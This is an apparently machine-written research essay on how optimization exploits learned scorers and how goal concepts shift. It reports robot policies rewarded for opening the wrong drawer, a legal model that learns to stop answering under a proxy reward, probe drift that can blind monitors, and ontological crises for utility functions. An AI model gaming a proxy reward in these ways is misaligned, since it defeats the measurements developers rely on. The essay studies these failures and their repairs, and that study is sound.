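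In this report's terms, which are not those of Luo and colleagues, the boundary of Robometer's concept was too wide before training began. It stayed fixed while training moved the policy into the part that should have been outside. The experiment does not show how a goal concept inside an agent would behave, because the concept belonged to a separate scorer. It also does not test membership of an artifact kind, because the upper and middle drawers are both drawers on any theory of artifacts. Robometer's mistake was about which drawer the instruction meant.

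### Predicting which errors grow

Luo and colleagues explain the result with the reweighting formula. Before training, the average score on the drawer task was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-object failures and 0.32 for all attempts together. Successes and wrong-object failures both scored well above the overall average, so both should become more common as attempts that achieved little become less common. For wrong-object failures to increase, they only have to score higher than the outcomes they replace, not higher than successes.

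This can be tested before training by running the initial policy, labeling each attempt as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure, scoring every attempt, and comparing the average score of the wrong-object failures with that of the attempts they compete with. The test took 120 to 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 for a single training run.

In Luo and colleagues' second task, the robot had to stack a bright red cube on a wooden block while another cube, the decoy, stood nearby. The initial policy chose a cube mainly by its position, so when it stacked the decoy, it did so instead of stacking the target. Robometer gave higher scores to stacks made with the cube in the second position, whichever cube that was. Luo and colleagues therefore predicted that wrong stacks would increase only when a nearly red decoy stood in the second position. In that arrangement, wrong stacks rose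 from 20 to 69 per cent of attempts. When the cubes swapped places, wrong stacks fell from 18 per cent to zero. Wrong stacks also disappeared in a third arrangement, where the target was back in the first position but the policy was trained on both a nearly red and a blue decoy.

The test gave the right answer in all nine studies where Luo and colleagues used it, and they made seven of the predictions before training. But using it requires knowing which outcomes compete. With the cubes exchanged, wrong stacks averaged 0.52 and all attempts averaged 0.34, so comparing wrong stacks with the overall average would have suggested an increase. Predicting correctly also required knowing that this policy trades one cube for the other.

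The formula is also only approximate for a policy whose network changes freely, because training can create behaviour that the base distribution lacked. Based on the initial attempts, it predicted that wrong-drawer failures would rise by 7.2 points, but the average rise over eight training runs was 10.2. It is more accurate for a restricted policy that only chooses among 24 fixed noise patterns for a frozen controller. Across 26 such settings, the rank correlation between predicted and measured changes in wrong-object failures was 0.89.

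Under stronger pressure, the restricted policy's wrong-object failures also rose in one drawer run from 8 to 54 of 64 attempts, while its successes fell from 12 to 4. The highest-scoring attempts in that run were wrong-object failures, just as the look-alikes score highest in the paperclip factory. Luo and colleagues therefore regard a rise in success alongside a growing error, and the familiar decline in success, as two stages of the same process.

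*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that nobody can locate in advance the point at which further optimization becomes harmful, and that general-purpose AI therefore needs a principled limit on optimization. The robot results qualify this argument but do not refute it. People can sometimes predict whether a kind of error will become more common if they have already identified it and it occurs in the base distribution. The test does not predict when success will begin to fall, and it can miss rare errors. An error that occurs once in 10,000 attempts has only a 5 per cent chance of appearing at least once in 512. If it does not appear, nobody will know to label it, but strong optimization could still make it common.

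Weaker optimization did not solve the problem in these experiments. Wrong-object failures were already increasing at the earliest checkpoint Luo and colleagues examined, and they kept increasing as the policy moved further from its starting point. The same overlap between good and bad outcomes would also be a problem for methods that limit search, such as a quantilizer, which picks at random from the better-scoring part of the base distribution.

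### Removing the reward for the wrong object

Luo and colleagues tested a repair that keeps Robometer's rule but changes the images it scores. After each attempt, a program restores the simulator to its state at each of the eight video frames. It moves every object the instruction doesn't name back to its starting position and leaves the robot and the named object where they were in that frame. It then renders the frames again and has Robometer score them. If the robot opened only the upper drawer, the new frames show it in front of an unchanged cabinet.

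This lowered the average score of wrong-drawer failures among the initial policy's attempts from 0.61 to 0.19, below the new overall average of 0.27, while successes still averaged 0.61. After training on the new scores, simulated success rose to about 31 per cent and wrong-drawer failures were at 16 per cent, almost the same as after training on true completion. In the stacking arrangement where the error had grown, wrong stacks disappeared and success rose from 19 to 82 per cent. On the physical robot, policies trained this way opened the wrong drawer in 10.8 per cent of 120 trials and succeeded in 18.3 per cent.

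Two controls help show why it worked. Rendering the frames again without returning anything to its place did not help, and three stacking runs ended with 47 to 91 wrong stacks out of 128. A simpler rule, which gave no reward if any unnamed object had moved more than a millimetre, was much worse than doing nothing. On the drawer task, 85 of the initial policy's 88 successes had moved another drawer at least that far. Training on the rule reduced successes from 88 to 25 of 512 attempts.

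The repair has the considerable advantage of needing no labels of success or failure, but somebody must specify which objects the instruction names, and the simulator must be able to put the others back. The distinction that Robometer failed to make therefore comes from outside it. The repair has no clear equivalent for a paperclip scorer that accepts B, because the fault would lie in the object itself and the picture contains nothing else to put back. One could render an attempt to hold a sheet of paper with each clip, but that would build a test of function into the pictures. Retraining the scorer on examples of B would be the more obvious remedy, but then the concept would no longer be fixed.

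### A legal model that stops answering

A study of legal reasoning shows a much more visible failure. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, an open language model, on yes-or-no legal questions. The reward depended only on how many citations and legal terms the response contained and how long it was, not on whether it answered the question correctly or at all.

The proxy score climbed steadily during training, but accuracy on 320 separate questions fell from 50.0 to 7.2 per cent. Random guessing would have scored about 50 per cent. The trained model did worse mainly because it often didn't answer. The share of its responses that ended with a properly formatted "yes" or "no" fell from 90 per cent before training to 10.9 per cent afterwards.

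Sahoo and Shenk call this strategic abstention, and they prove that never answering is an optimal policy if an answer adds nothing to the score. They also acknowledge a simpler explanation, that the length limit may have cut off many answers. Responses were limited to 256 tokens (word fragments), and the instructions required the answer to come last. The reward kept increasing with length up to about 308 words, more than would fit, and by the end of training responses filled the whole allowance. Running the trained model with a higher limit would help distinguish the two explanations.

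It is also unclear whether the model's legal reasoning got worse. Of the roughly 35 questions it did answer, it got 65.7 per cent right, compared with 55.6 per cent before training. On a smaller set of questions, it answered only five and got one right. The study used only one training run, so it is good evidence that this reward can ruin a model's answers, but it gives little indication of how often that would happen.

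The robot study is more informative about learned concepts because Robometer had learned something close to the intended concept, and most of its judgments were sound. Sahoo and Shenk wrote their scoring rule by hand and deliberately left out correctness, so it had no boundary between right and wrong answers for search to exploit. A developer who measured accuracy would have noticed the legal model's collapse. The robot's failure would have been harder to notice, because its success rate improved as it opened the wrong drawer more often.

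Detecting either failure requires a measurement that does not share the proxy's weaknesses. Sahoo and Shenk designed a score to flag responses that merely look lawyerly, but it depended mostly on length, the feature that training increased most. After training, nearly every response scored close to the maximum, whether or not it was right. Luo and colleagues avoided this problem by recording the positions of the drawers and cubes. For a paperclip factory, the equivalent would be to try a sample of the clips on loose sheets of paper.

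## How training changes the encoding of a concept

Robometer stayed frozen, but developers often retrain a scorer once a policy has learned to exploit it. An agent's own concepts can also change with further training. Machine learning researchers call such changes "drift", a word with two senses.

In work on data streams, concept drift is a change over time in P(y|x), the probability that y is the correct label for input x. If an office starts counting plastic clips as paperclips, a classifier that learned from steel clips may reject them even though the classifier itself hasn't changed. Representation drift, the change in a network's encoding described earlier, can occur while every correct label stays the same. Search against a frozen scorer involves neither kind of drift, because it changes only which inputs the scorer receives.

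A simple model shows how such drift can leave a boundary in place. Suppose a network represents an object by h, a list of the activity levels of its units at one layer, and counts the object as a paperclip if w · h exceeds a threshold, where w is a direction in the same space. If further training rotates h and w together, w · h stays the same for every object, and so does the boundary. However, a monitor that still uses the old w will pick up only 87 per cent (cos 30°) of the signal after a rotation of 30 degrees, and none after 90 degrees. Training can also move the boundary without changing h for any object, by lowering the threshold so that the network counts new objects as paperclips.

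### Summarizing a concept by its region

Tang, Saini and colleagues (2026), in *Capsule Lens*, describe a way to track the region that a concept occupies inside a network. They collect about 50 examples of the concept, such as photographs of dogs, and record the network's activity for each one as a vector. Three measurements then summarize the region:

- The axis is the average direction of the vectors, after scaling each to length 1.
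- The span is the largest cosine distance between the axis and any example. For two directions at an angle θ, the cosine distance is 1 − cos θ, which is 0 if they coincide and 1 if they are at right angles.
- The norm band runs from the length of the shortest vector to that of the longest.

Repeating the procedure later in training shows whether the axis has rotated, the span has widened, or both. A probe, a simple classifier fit to a network's internal activity, can lose accuracy for either reason, so a drop in accuracy alone doesn't show which change occurred.

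Tang and colleagues applied the method to three training runs. In the first, they trained CLIP, a model that learns to match images with captions, from scratch. In the second, they trained the vision-language model Qwen2-VL to answer questions about images, using PPO, a common reinforcement learning method. In the third, they trained the language model Qwen2.5-1.5B on school mathematics with GRPO, a method that rewards answers for being better than other answers to the same question. They tracked visual concepts in the first two runs and 18 groups of words from the mathematics problems, such as words for addition or for minutes, in the third.

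| Training | Rotation of the axis (cosine distance) | Change in span |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP from scratch | 0.65 to 0.87 in the last block | wider in earlier blocks; from about 0.61 to 0.28 in the last |
| Qwen2-VL with PPO | about 0.026 in the final layer, much less earlier | almost none |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B with GRPO | below 0.00001 on average in every layer | more than 0.005 for only 7 of 18 concepts in the final layer |

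The CLIP axes turned by roughly 70 to 80 degrees, the PPO axes by 13 degrees and the GRPO axes by about 0.2 degrees. The CLIP rotation is measured from the tenth epoch (pass through the data) because an untrained network has no meaningful axes. Under GRPO, the words for minutes changed most. Their span in the final layer shrank from 0.711 to 0.594, while the axis hardly moved.

The two runs that most resemble the optimization of a finished model left most concept regions nearly where they were. This is weaker evidence for stable boundaries than it appears, because many of the regions hardly separate members from non-members. In the language-model part of Qwen2-VL-2B, the average region contained about 95 per cent of new examples of its concept, but also about 92 per cent of images without the concept (calculated from the separation score that Tang and colleagues report). A "dog" region that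 contains nearly every photograph could stay fixed while the network changed which animals it treats as dogs. The regions for mathematical concepts were more selective but still contained around 60 per cent of non-members.

The narrowing under GRPO may also be smaller than it seems, because a single extreme example determines the span. When Tang and colleagues ignored the outermost 5 per cent of examples, spans fell to between 71 and 83 per cent of their full size on average. Under GRPO, the span for minutes fell to 84 per cent of its earlier value, so two or three unusual sentences moving inward could account for the change.

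Sampling error is a smaller worry. Axes fitted to two separate sets of 50 images of the same concept differed by 0.014 on average, more than half the PPO rotation. But the GRPO axes moved by less than a thousandth of that amount, which would be almost impossible unless Tang and colleagues used the same examples at every checkpoint. If they did the same for PPO, most of the sampling error cancels and the rotation is real.

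The training was also mild. GRPO ran for 750 steps on 500 problems and raised accuracy on new problems only from 51.2 to 53.6 per cent. PPO ran for 200 steps and adjusted a small set of added weights. Neither run rewarded the model for producing instances of the tracked concepts, as a paperclip factory would reward a model for making paperclips. Tang and colleagues present the three patterns as hypotheses for larger studies, which is about as much as the evidence supports.

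### Measurements that disagree

*Beyond Fixed Directions* (Nabi, 2026) studied a similar training method and found far more rotation. Nabi compared the small model Qwen3-0.6B with a version that someone else had trained with GRPO on school mathematics, looking in each for an internal direction that separated 200 reasoning problems from 200 factual questions. A probe fitted separately to each model distinguished the two groups almost perfectly. But the cosine between the old and new directions averaged only 0.453, an angle of about 63 degrees, and fell to 0.17 in the middle layers.

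Part of the disagreement with Tang and colleagues may come from what each study measured. Their axis is the average direction of one concept's examples, while Nabi's direction is the difference between the averages of two groups. Suppose every vector shares a common component of length 10, and the two groups' averages lie 0.5 to either side of it. If the difference then turns by 63 degrees around the common component, each group's average direction moves by a cosine distance of only about 0.001. A concept's axis can therefore stay stable while the direction that distinguishes it from its neighbours changes substantially.

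This can't be the whole explanation, because Nabi also found that the vectors for the same prompt had changed a great deal, with an average cosine of 0.49 in the final layer. The outside checkpoint may have been trained much more heavily, but Nabi doesn't know its training settings. Nabi also didn't compare this direction with unrelated ones, so we can't tell whether it moved unusually far. Word counts alone separated the two groups of prompts nearly perfectly, so the direction may track vocabulary rather than reasoning.

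A probe trained on the original model can still work after further training rotates a concept's direction by a large angle. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that distillation, in which a model learns from another model's outputs, rotated directions by 30 to 35 degrees. Yet the performance of probes from the original models changed only by between −0.011 and +0.010. Directions unrelated to safety rotated about as much as the safety direction that the probes used. A probe can keep working if part of the rotation is in directions along which the examples hardly vary.

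Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, found that a probe fitted to the base model became less accurate as training continued. Each prompt paired several names with tasks, added distracting text and then asked for one name's task, which the probe predicted from the network's activity. Over a run of GRPO on programming problems, the probe's accuracy fell from 0.864 to 0.714. The accuracy of probes refitted at each checkpoint fell only to 0.792. Refitting thus recovered about half of the loss, but this doesn't show how much of the loss came from rotation of the encoding and how much from missing information.

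The effect on a concept's encoding also seems to depend on the kind of training. Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, trained four models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on mathematics and programming. For each of seven concepts, including refusal and power-seeking, they measured the distance between the average vectors of positive and negative examples. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers, shortened this distance for several concepts, while reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers mostly preserved it. Behaviour on their alignment tests also shifted more after supervised fine-tuning, by an average of about 5 percentage points, compared with 1.5 after reinforcement learning.

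Across checkpoints, changes in distance correlated with changes in behaviour, with correlations ranging from 0.57 for coordination to 0.95 for power-seeking. This is the best evidence among these studies that changes in encoding accompany changes in behaviour. But the distance between averages is an incomplete measure of separation. If every vector shrank by a tenth, the distance would too, yet the two groups would be just as easy to tell apart. Measuring the distance also can't detect rotation.

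Two measures of change can give different results for the same training run. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) reports that a model's raw activations stayed very similar throughout fine-tuning, with a cosine similarity above 0.96. The same activations looked substantially different when a sparse autoencoder, a second network, re-expressed them as a small number of active features.

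Concepts that training targets directly may be the least stable. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li et al., 2025) compared base models with versions trained further to follow instructions. The direction that separates true statements from false ones stayed much the same, and researchers could use the base model's version to intervene on the later model. The refusal direction changed, and the base model's version had little effect on the later model. Developers deliberately train models to refuse harmful requests at this stage, whereas the models have already learned most of their facts. If this generalizes, training on paperclips would put an agent's concept of a paperclip at more risk than training on arithmetic would.

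### When a better policy makes its scorer look worse

Most of these studies track a concept inside a model that is learning something else. Retraining a scorer, by contrast, is meant to change the concept's boundary. Developers have good reason to do it, since a frozen scorer keeps whatever errors the policy has learned to exploit. But the policy determines what new data they can collect.

*Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits* (Cieślak and Łubiński, 2026) studies tasks in which success requires two conditions, F and M. A paperclip order, for example, might require that a clip grips paper (F) and uses less than a gram of steel (M). One scorer assesses only F, but the developers check it against overall success. They use AUC, the chance that the scorer ranks a random success above a random failure, with ties counting as half. Robometer scored 85 per cent on this measure.

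Failures come in two kinds. Some fail F, while others satisfy F and fail only M. If q is the share of all failures that already satisfy F, then

AUC = (1 − q) · A_own + q · A_cross.

A_own is the scorer's AUC against clips that don't grip, which are the failures it is supposed to catch. A_cross is its AUC against clips that grip but are too heavy. A perfect grip scorer has A_own = 1, but it gives heavy clips that grip the same score as successful ones, so A_cross = 0.5 and the formula reduces to 1 − q/2. If 20 of every 100 failures grip paper, its AUC is 0.90. Once the policy has learned to make clips that grip, perhaps 96 of every 100 failures do, and its AUC falls to 0.52, barely better than chance.

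Cieślak and Łubiński found this pattern in two tasks. In one, a language model designed engines that had to be feasible to make (F) and meet a mass target (M). In the other, it solved mathematics problems, and its answers had to be in a box (F) and correct (M).

| Task and policy | Overall success per attempt | Condition F met | AUC of the F scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| engines, before training | 2.6% | 26% | 0.80 |
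| engines, after training | 9.5% | 87% | 0.51 |
| mathematics, before training | 30.2% | 42% | 0.92 |
| mathematics, after training | 64.7% | 98% | 0.51 |

The mathematics scorer still performed its intended task well. Its AUC against answers without a box was 0.997 before the policy's training and 0.995 after. An exact check of condition F on stored outputs showed the same collapse, from 0.83 to 0.52 for engines and from 0.92 to 0.52 for mathematics.

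Even when q is known, the audit can fail to determine A_own. With q = 0.96, an AUC of 0.506 is consistent with a perfect scorer (A_own = 1) if A_cross is 0.485, and with one that ranks every F failure above every success (A_own = 0) if A_cross is 0.527. Cieślak and Łubiński prove that the AUC gives no information about A_own when q is at least as large as both the AUC and 1 minus the AUC.

The audit can also rank the worse of two scorers higher. In the engine task, a learned scorer had A_own = 0.966 and A_cross = 0.519, compared with 1 and 0.5 for the exact check. The learned scorer makes more mistakes about feasibility but picks up a little information about mass. It scores 0.034 lower on A_own and 0.019 higher on A_cross, so its AUC is higher once q exceeds 0.034/(0.034 + 0.019), or about 0.64. After training, q was 0.97, and the learned scorer had an AUC of 0.532, compared with 0.515 for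 the exact check. A developer who kept the scorer with the higher AUC would have replaced a correct concept of feasibility with one that had begun to include mass.

### Retraining on what the policy now produces

The natural response to a falling AUC is to retrain the scorer on fresh outputs. Cieślak and Łubiński tested this on a benchmark in which language models propose ways of processing heart recordings. A proposal met condition F if it was valid and stayed within limits on running time, processor cycles and memory. They tested four settings, combining outputs from two model families, Llama and Phi, with two kinds of scorer, a small neural network and a set of decision trees. On outputs from before the policy's training, the original scorers ranked proposals by F perfectly, with an AUC of 1.000.

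After that training, failures of F became scarce. In the Llama runs, none of the evaluable sets of outputs contained a usable failure, and in the Phi runs 64 to 72 per cent contained none. Cieślak and Łubiński compared three ways of retraining.

Retraining on overall success did the most damage. On the earlier outputs, the neural networks' AUC for F fell by 0.09 to 0.12 and the trees' by 0.43 to 0.48, which left the trees close to guessing. On outputs from Gemma, a third family not used in the retraining, AUC fell by 0.29 to 0.51. When the retrained scorers screened 16 candidates, the share of selected proposals that broke the limits rose by 1 to 5.5 percentage points, and overall success fell by 2 to 6 points. The direction was the same in all ten divisions of the data in each of the four settings, but the divisions overlap, so each setting counts as only one experiment.

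Retraining with correct labels for F did much less damage, but AUC for F still fell by 0.235 in the Llama setting with decision trees. The labels were correct but included almost no failures to show where the limits lay. AUC fell little or not at all in the other settings, so most of the damage from the first method came from its wrong labels. On this benchmark, the evidence that missing failures are harmful on their own comes mainly from one setting.

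The third method kept the correct labels and added an equal number of outputs from before the policy's training. These older outputs supplied the failures that the new policy no longer produced. The AUC for F stayed at 1.000 in all four settings and was at least 0.998 on the Gemma outputs.

A smaller test used a vaguer condition, that a text should not express annoyance, with labels from annotators. With only eight annoyed texts in the training data, the scorer's AUC for that condition was 0.545. Adding 80 random texts raised it to 0.550, while adding 80 annoyed texts raised it to 0.606.

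Retraining didn't reliably improve the audit's AUC, the measure used to trigger it. Cieślak and Łubiński had predicted that retraining on overall success would raise this AUC by at least 0.05 for both Phi scorers, but it rose by 0.042 for one and fell by 0.012 for the other. They also calculated that retraining this way whenever AUC fell by 0.05 would have replaced all four of the original, perfectly ranking scorers and reduced the average AUC for F from 1.000 to 0.719.

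None of this directly concerns artifact kinds, but it closely parallels Millikan's account of function, on which a process selects for grip only if some competing designs lack it. Retraining likewise needs examples that lack grip to keep grip in the scorer's concept of a paperclip. If every clip the factory now makes can hold paper, the new data contain no such examples, and the scorer may come to rely on whatever distinguishes light clips from heavy ones. It could then accept B, the microscopic wire, which is lighter than any of them.

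### Restoring the missing failures

An auditor can check whether the scorer still recognizes failures of F by labeling failures by cause and testing the scorer on the relevant ones. This requires more labels as the policy improves. At q = 0.97, finding 50 failures of F takes about 1,700 labels, and if the policy never fails F, there are none to find.

Cieślak and Łubiński instead propose building two test sets from stored failures, with different known values of q, and solving the resulting pair of equations. Suppose a scorer's AUC is 0.90 on a set with q = 0.2 and 0.60 on one with q = 0.8. Then 0.8 · A_own + 0.2 · A_cross = 0.90 and 0.2 · A_own + 0.8 · A_cross = 0.60, which gives A_own = 1 and A_cross = 0.5. If each AUC is off by at most 0.01, the error in A_own is at most about 0.017, regardless of how good the current policy is. The method requires each kind of failure to look the same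 in both sets, so using outputs from two stages of training instead could mislead, because the later failures may be harder to recognize.

We don't know how often this problem occurs in practice. Cieślak and Łubiński point out that current systems score separate criteria, combine them into one reward and collect fresh data from the policy, but they don't identify a developer who runs the whole loop they describe. All their retraining experiments used small scorers, and in the main experiments a program could check the condition exactly. No one has tested whether a large reward model would forget a vaguer condition as quickly or retain it from its earlier training.

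The repair also depends on which failures are in the archive, because output from the first policy protects the boundary only where that policy used to fail. If the policy produced clips that were too loose or too brittle but never a microscopic one, adding its output to the new data would help the scorer keep rejecting loose and brittle clips but would give it no information about B.

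## What happens to a goal when the world model changes

An archive of labelled clips helps only while the system's model of the world still represents clips. An agent that adopts a new model may find nothing in it that matches the terms of its goal. Peter de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, called this an ontological crisis. His example is an agent that must keep a region of space at a certain temperature and defines temperature by the movement of atoms. If it replaces classical physics with a quantum model in which atoms are not clearly defined objects, the old definition no longer applies to anything.

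An agent with a fixed ontology never faces this problem, but de Blanc thinks such an agent could not be very powerful. An agent also avoids the problem if its goal concerns only its own inputs, which stay the same whatever model explains them. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent with unlimited computing power, maximizes a reward input, for example. De Blanc rejects this solution because such an agent may manipulate its own inputs, as in the case of the strawberry picture. The problem therefore threatens agents that have goals about the outside world and can revise their model of it.

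### Carrying a utility function across

De Blanc's procedure applies to models with a finite list of hidden states. For each action x, a matrix Tˣ gives the probability of moving from any state to any other, and a matrix A gives the probability of each observation in each state. The subscript 0 marks the old model and 1 the new one. A map φ assigns to each new state s a probability distribution over old states t, and the new utility is the average of the old utilities:

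U₁(s) = Σ φ(t|s) · U₀(t), summed over all old states t.

To find φ, de Blanc also constructs a map back, φ⁻¹, which need not be an exact inverse. Together, the maps should let each model approximately reproduce the other's predictions. If the agent translates a new state into the old model, predicts the effect of an action there, and translates the result back, the answer should be close to the new model's own prediction, so φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ should be close to T₁ˣ. The two models should also predict similar observations, so A₀φ should be close to A₁. The same conditions apply in the other direction. A program then adjusts both maps, without using the names of the states, to minimize the total KL divergence between each model's own predictions and those obtained through the other.

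In de Blanc's worked example, an agent believes it is in a corridor of four squares. It can step left or right, and it sees only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five squares. The table shows the best map from ten runs of the program. The last column applies the same map to a goal that de Blanc doesn't consider, standing on the third of the four old squares.

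| New square | Matching old square | Utility if the goal was old square 4 | Utility if the goal was old square 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 (probability 0.503) or 3 (0.496) | 0 | 0.496 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

For the original goal, the agent should stand at the right end of the longer corridor, as most people would expect. De Blanc also mentions the possibility, which he finds far-fetched, that the agent might stop one square short, where the old corridor would have ended. Which is right depends on why somebody wanted the agent there. An agent guarding a door in the end wall should walk to the end, but one that has to stand under a lamp three steps from the entrance should stop short. The procedure compares only the structure of the two models, so it can't take the reason into account.

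With the other goal, the middle square is worth about half. That figure reflects doubt about which old square it corresponds to, but the agent treats the square as half achieving the goal. Translating the new middle square into the old model and back returns the same square with a probability of only 0.276, although De Blanc describes the round trip between the models as close to lossless in both directions.

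De Blanc's procedure could assign a paperclip that doesn't grip the same utility as one that does, though de Blanc doesn't draw this conclusion. Suppose the old model has one state, "clip in the tray", and the new model has two, one for a clip that grips and one for a clip that looks the same but doesn't. If neither the agent's camera nor any of its actions would reveal the difference, both new states match the old one equally well and both should inherit its full utility. The procedure preserves the goal only in terms of what the agent could sense and do, which may not capture everything its builders meant.

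De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and meant it as a starting point. The method would take too much computation for large models, and it assumes that the agent's sensors and actions never change. The program also found several local optima, solutions that no small adjustment improves, so two agents with the same models could end up with different goals.

### A goal that chemistry can define

A goal that physical science can state exactly might avoid these difficulties. *Diamond maximizer* (Yudkowsky, 2015) poses the problem of specifying a program that would make as much diamond as possible given vast computing power. The amount of diamond is the number of carbon atoms covalently bonded to exactly four other carbon atoms, where a carbon atom is any nucleus with six protons, whatever its number of neutrons. The utility of a history of the universe is the total time that carbon atoms spend bonded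 in this way, so the formula has the same form as the paperclip maximizer's. Yudkowsky chose diamond to show that goals are hard to specify even when they involve none of the complexity of human values.

The definition is crisp but differs slightly from the ordinary concept of diamond. It counts the central atom in each molecule of neopentane, a gas, because that atom has four carbon neighbours. This does little harm, since only one in five of neopentane's carbon atoms counts, whereas nearly every atom in a large diamond does. Yudkowsky allows any crisp definition, as long as people wouldn't refuse to call its maximum diamond.

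Applying the definition inside the agent's model is harder. AIXI considers every program that could predict its inputs. The best of these programs may contain a detailed simulation of atoms, but nothing indicates which part of its memory stands for carbon. *Ontology identification*, an article that develops the diamond problem, therefore considers a variant, AIXI-atomic. All of this agent's hypotheses describe universes of indivisible classical atoms, with carbon labelled as type 6, and its utility function counts the type-6 atoms bound to exactly four others.

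Real carbon atoms have parts. A sensible agent that discovered nuclear physics would decide that "carbon" had meant nuclei with six protons all along, and keep making diamonds. According to the article, nobody has proposed a formula for this step, which it calls utility rebinding, even for an agent with unlimited computing power.

### An agent that keeps its first ontology

One can object that AIXI-atomic doesn't need to rebind anything. If an agent's prior (the probabilities it assigns to hypotheses before any evidence) and its goal use the same ontology, the agent can never abandon that ontology. It will either explain each new observation in the old terms or become increasingly confused, but either way its utility function will stay defined. On this view, ontological crises happen only to agents designed to switch models.

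This is right about the agent, but it doesn't help anyone who wants diamonds. According to *Ontology identification*, AIXI-atomic would conclude from quantum experiments that a gigantic computer made of classical atoms was simulating quantum physics and controlling the agent's webcam. It would then try to increase the amount of diamond in the universe outside the simulation. The agent would place no value on the diamonds that people can see, since it would take them to be part of the simulation.

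The same behaviour would result if the agent could believe in quarks but its utility function gave every universe made of quarks the same value, c. Suppose it assigned such universes a probability of 0.999. The expected utility of an action a would be

0.999 · c + 0.001 · E(diamond | a, fundamental carbon).

The first term is the same for every action, so only the second affects the agent's choices. The agent would act as if it were certain that it was in the unlikely universe. Refusing to change ontology thus keeps the goal defined, but the goal no longer concerns anything its builders can observe.

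The objection also applies to few realistic systems. An agent with limited computing power wouldn't model an aircraft atom by atom. It would describe the aircraft in terms of wings for aerodynamics and atoms for chemistry, and would revise these descriptions whenever it found more efficient ones. *Ontology identification* predicts that such revisions will cause trouble long before an agent discovers new physics. Neural networks learn their internal descriptions from data, so programmers can't count on a network to keep the terms they used to write the goal.

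### Letting the parts inherit the value

Yudkowsky proposes "rescuing" the utility function in such cases. Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* gives the example of people who value warmth for its own sake and then learn that heat is the disordered motion of particles. They could conclude that warmth doesn't exist and that nothing in the universe has the value they had placed on it, or they could conclude that warmth was particle motion all along and go on valuing it. Yudkowsky recommends the second response. If X turns out to consist of Y, Y by default takes X's place in the utility function. Socks are a clearer example, since few people feel they have lost their socks when they learn that socks consist of woven threads.

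This is a recommendation, not a prediction. Arbital distinguishes a confused agent that hasn't decided what to do about warmth, one that has stopped caring about it, and one that now values particle motion. The last two are both consistent, and neither wants to become the other, so a desire for consistency can't settle which one the confused agent should become. Arbital appeals instead to the feelings the confused agent still has. People keep such feelings even if they accept a theory that implies they shouldn't, so they can change their minds later. An AI that rewrote itself to stop caring about warmth would have no such feelings left to make it reconsider.

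Sometimes it is better to rescue an earlier attitude than the current goal. Suppose someone believed that heat was a fluid called caloric and decided that caloric was what mattered. The closest real thing to caloric might be electricity, but it would be absurd to value electricity instead. Arbital suggests returning to the good feeling about warmth that led the person to value caloric. Whether a paperclip maximizer could return to an earlier attitude depends on what its designers gave it. If its goal was only ever a rule about outlines, it has no such attitude, even though its designers do.

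Heat is an easy case because it corresponds closely to one kind of motion. If people had valued the "heat" of chili peppers along with that of fireplaces, they would have had to decide whether both still mattered after discovering that they were different things. A similar choice arises with carbon-14, which has two more neutrons than ordinary carbon-12 but forms the same chemical bonds. *Ontology identification* compares asking whether carbon-14 counts as carbon to asking whether a chimpanzee counts as a person. In both cases, knowing the parts in full detail doesn't settle how much to care about an object that has most of them.

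*How toy models of ontology changes can be misleading* uses carbon-13 to argue that the question of how a goal applies under a new world model may have no answer. Suppose the only carbon an agent has seen is carbon-12. In its training data, diamonds are labeled good, while other arrangements of carbon-12 and all other elements are labeled bad. Treating carbon-13 like carbon-12 fits all the labels, and so does treating it like another element. Choosing between them requires an extra assumption, which a larger goal can supply. If the diamonds are for wedding rings, carbon-13 will do, but an agent that also cares about purity might exclude it.

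This argument is convincing for the case as described, but the case is artificial. About one in ninety natural carbon atoms is carbon-13, so an agent trained on real diamonds would have seen stones containing some carbon-13 labeled as diamonds. A commenter on *Implications of automated ontology identification* suggested that when the labels do leave a question open, assuming that a true decision boundary exists could help answer it. That helps only if the concept has such a boundary, and the evidence on how people sort artifacts gives little reason to expect one for paperclips.

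The agent could ask its programmers, but it would first have to find them. *Ontology identification* describes an agent that has been told programmers consist of carbon atoms, but can find only quantum fields in its universe. The article also suggests describing the target by its structure and searching for that structure again after each change of model. It roughly describes diamond as things made of six particles of each of three types, each joined to four similar things at the corners of a tetrahedron. This fits carbon-12, which has six protons, six neutrons and six electrons, but excludes carbon-13 and carbon-14, which Yudkowsky's definition includes. Even for diamond, then, the choice of description determines whether a borderline case counts.

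### Looking for a glider among cells

An agent has to find the parts of a familiar thing before it can value them. Work on natural latents aims to guarantee that the new model contains a matching concept. Without such a guarantee, the agent or its designers must search for a match. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which studies how to learn what an AI system knows, works through a small case of this search in *Finding gliders in the game of life*.

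The Game of Life is a grid of live and dead cells that change at each step according to simple rules. A glider is a pattern of five live cells that, in empty space, reappears one cell to the right and one cell down every four steps. ARC imagines scientists who don't know the rules and have only two sensors, A and B, on a diagonal 25 cells apart. Each sensor fires on 0.1 per cent of steps. If the sensors were independent, B would fire exactly 100 steps after A on 0.0001 per cent of steps, but the scientists see this pattern a hundred times as often. They suppose that some object travels from A to B and call it a glider. They then train a model to predict the readings, and it turns out to simulate the whole grid cell by cell, with no variable for gliders.

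ARC proposes looking inside the model to find out why the readings are correlated. An explanation that treats all cells as independent predicts a rate of only 0.0001 per cent. ARC then adds the possibility that the five cells of a glider appear by chance and meet nothing on their way, which raises the prediction to about 0.004 per cent, still less than half the observed rate. To find out whether a glider caused a particular signal, one checks whether the events in the explanation occurred that time.

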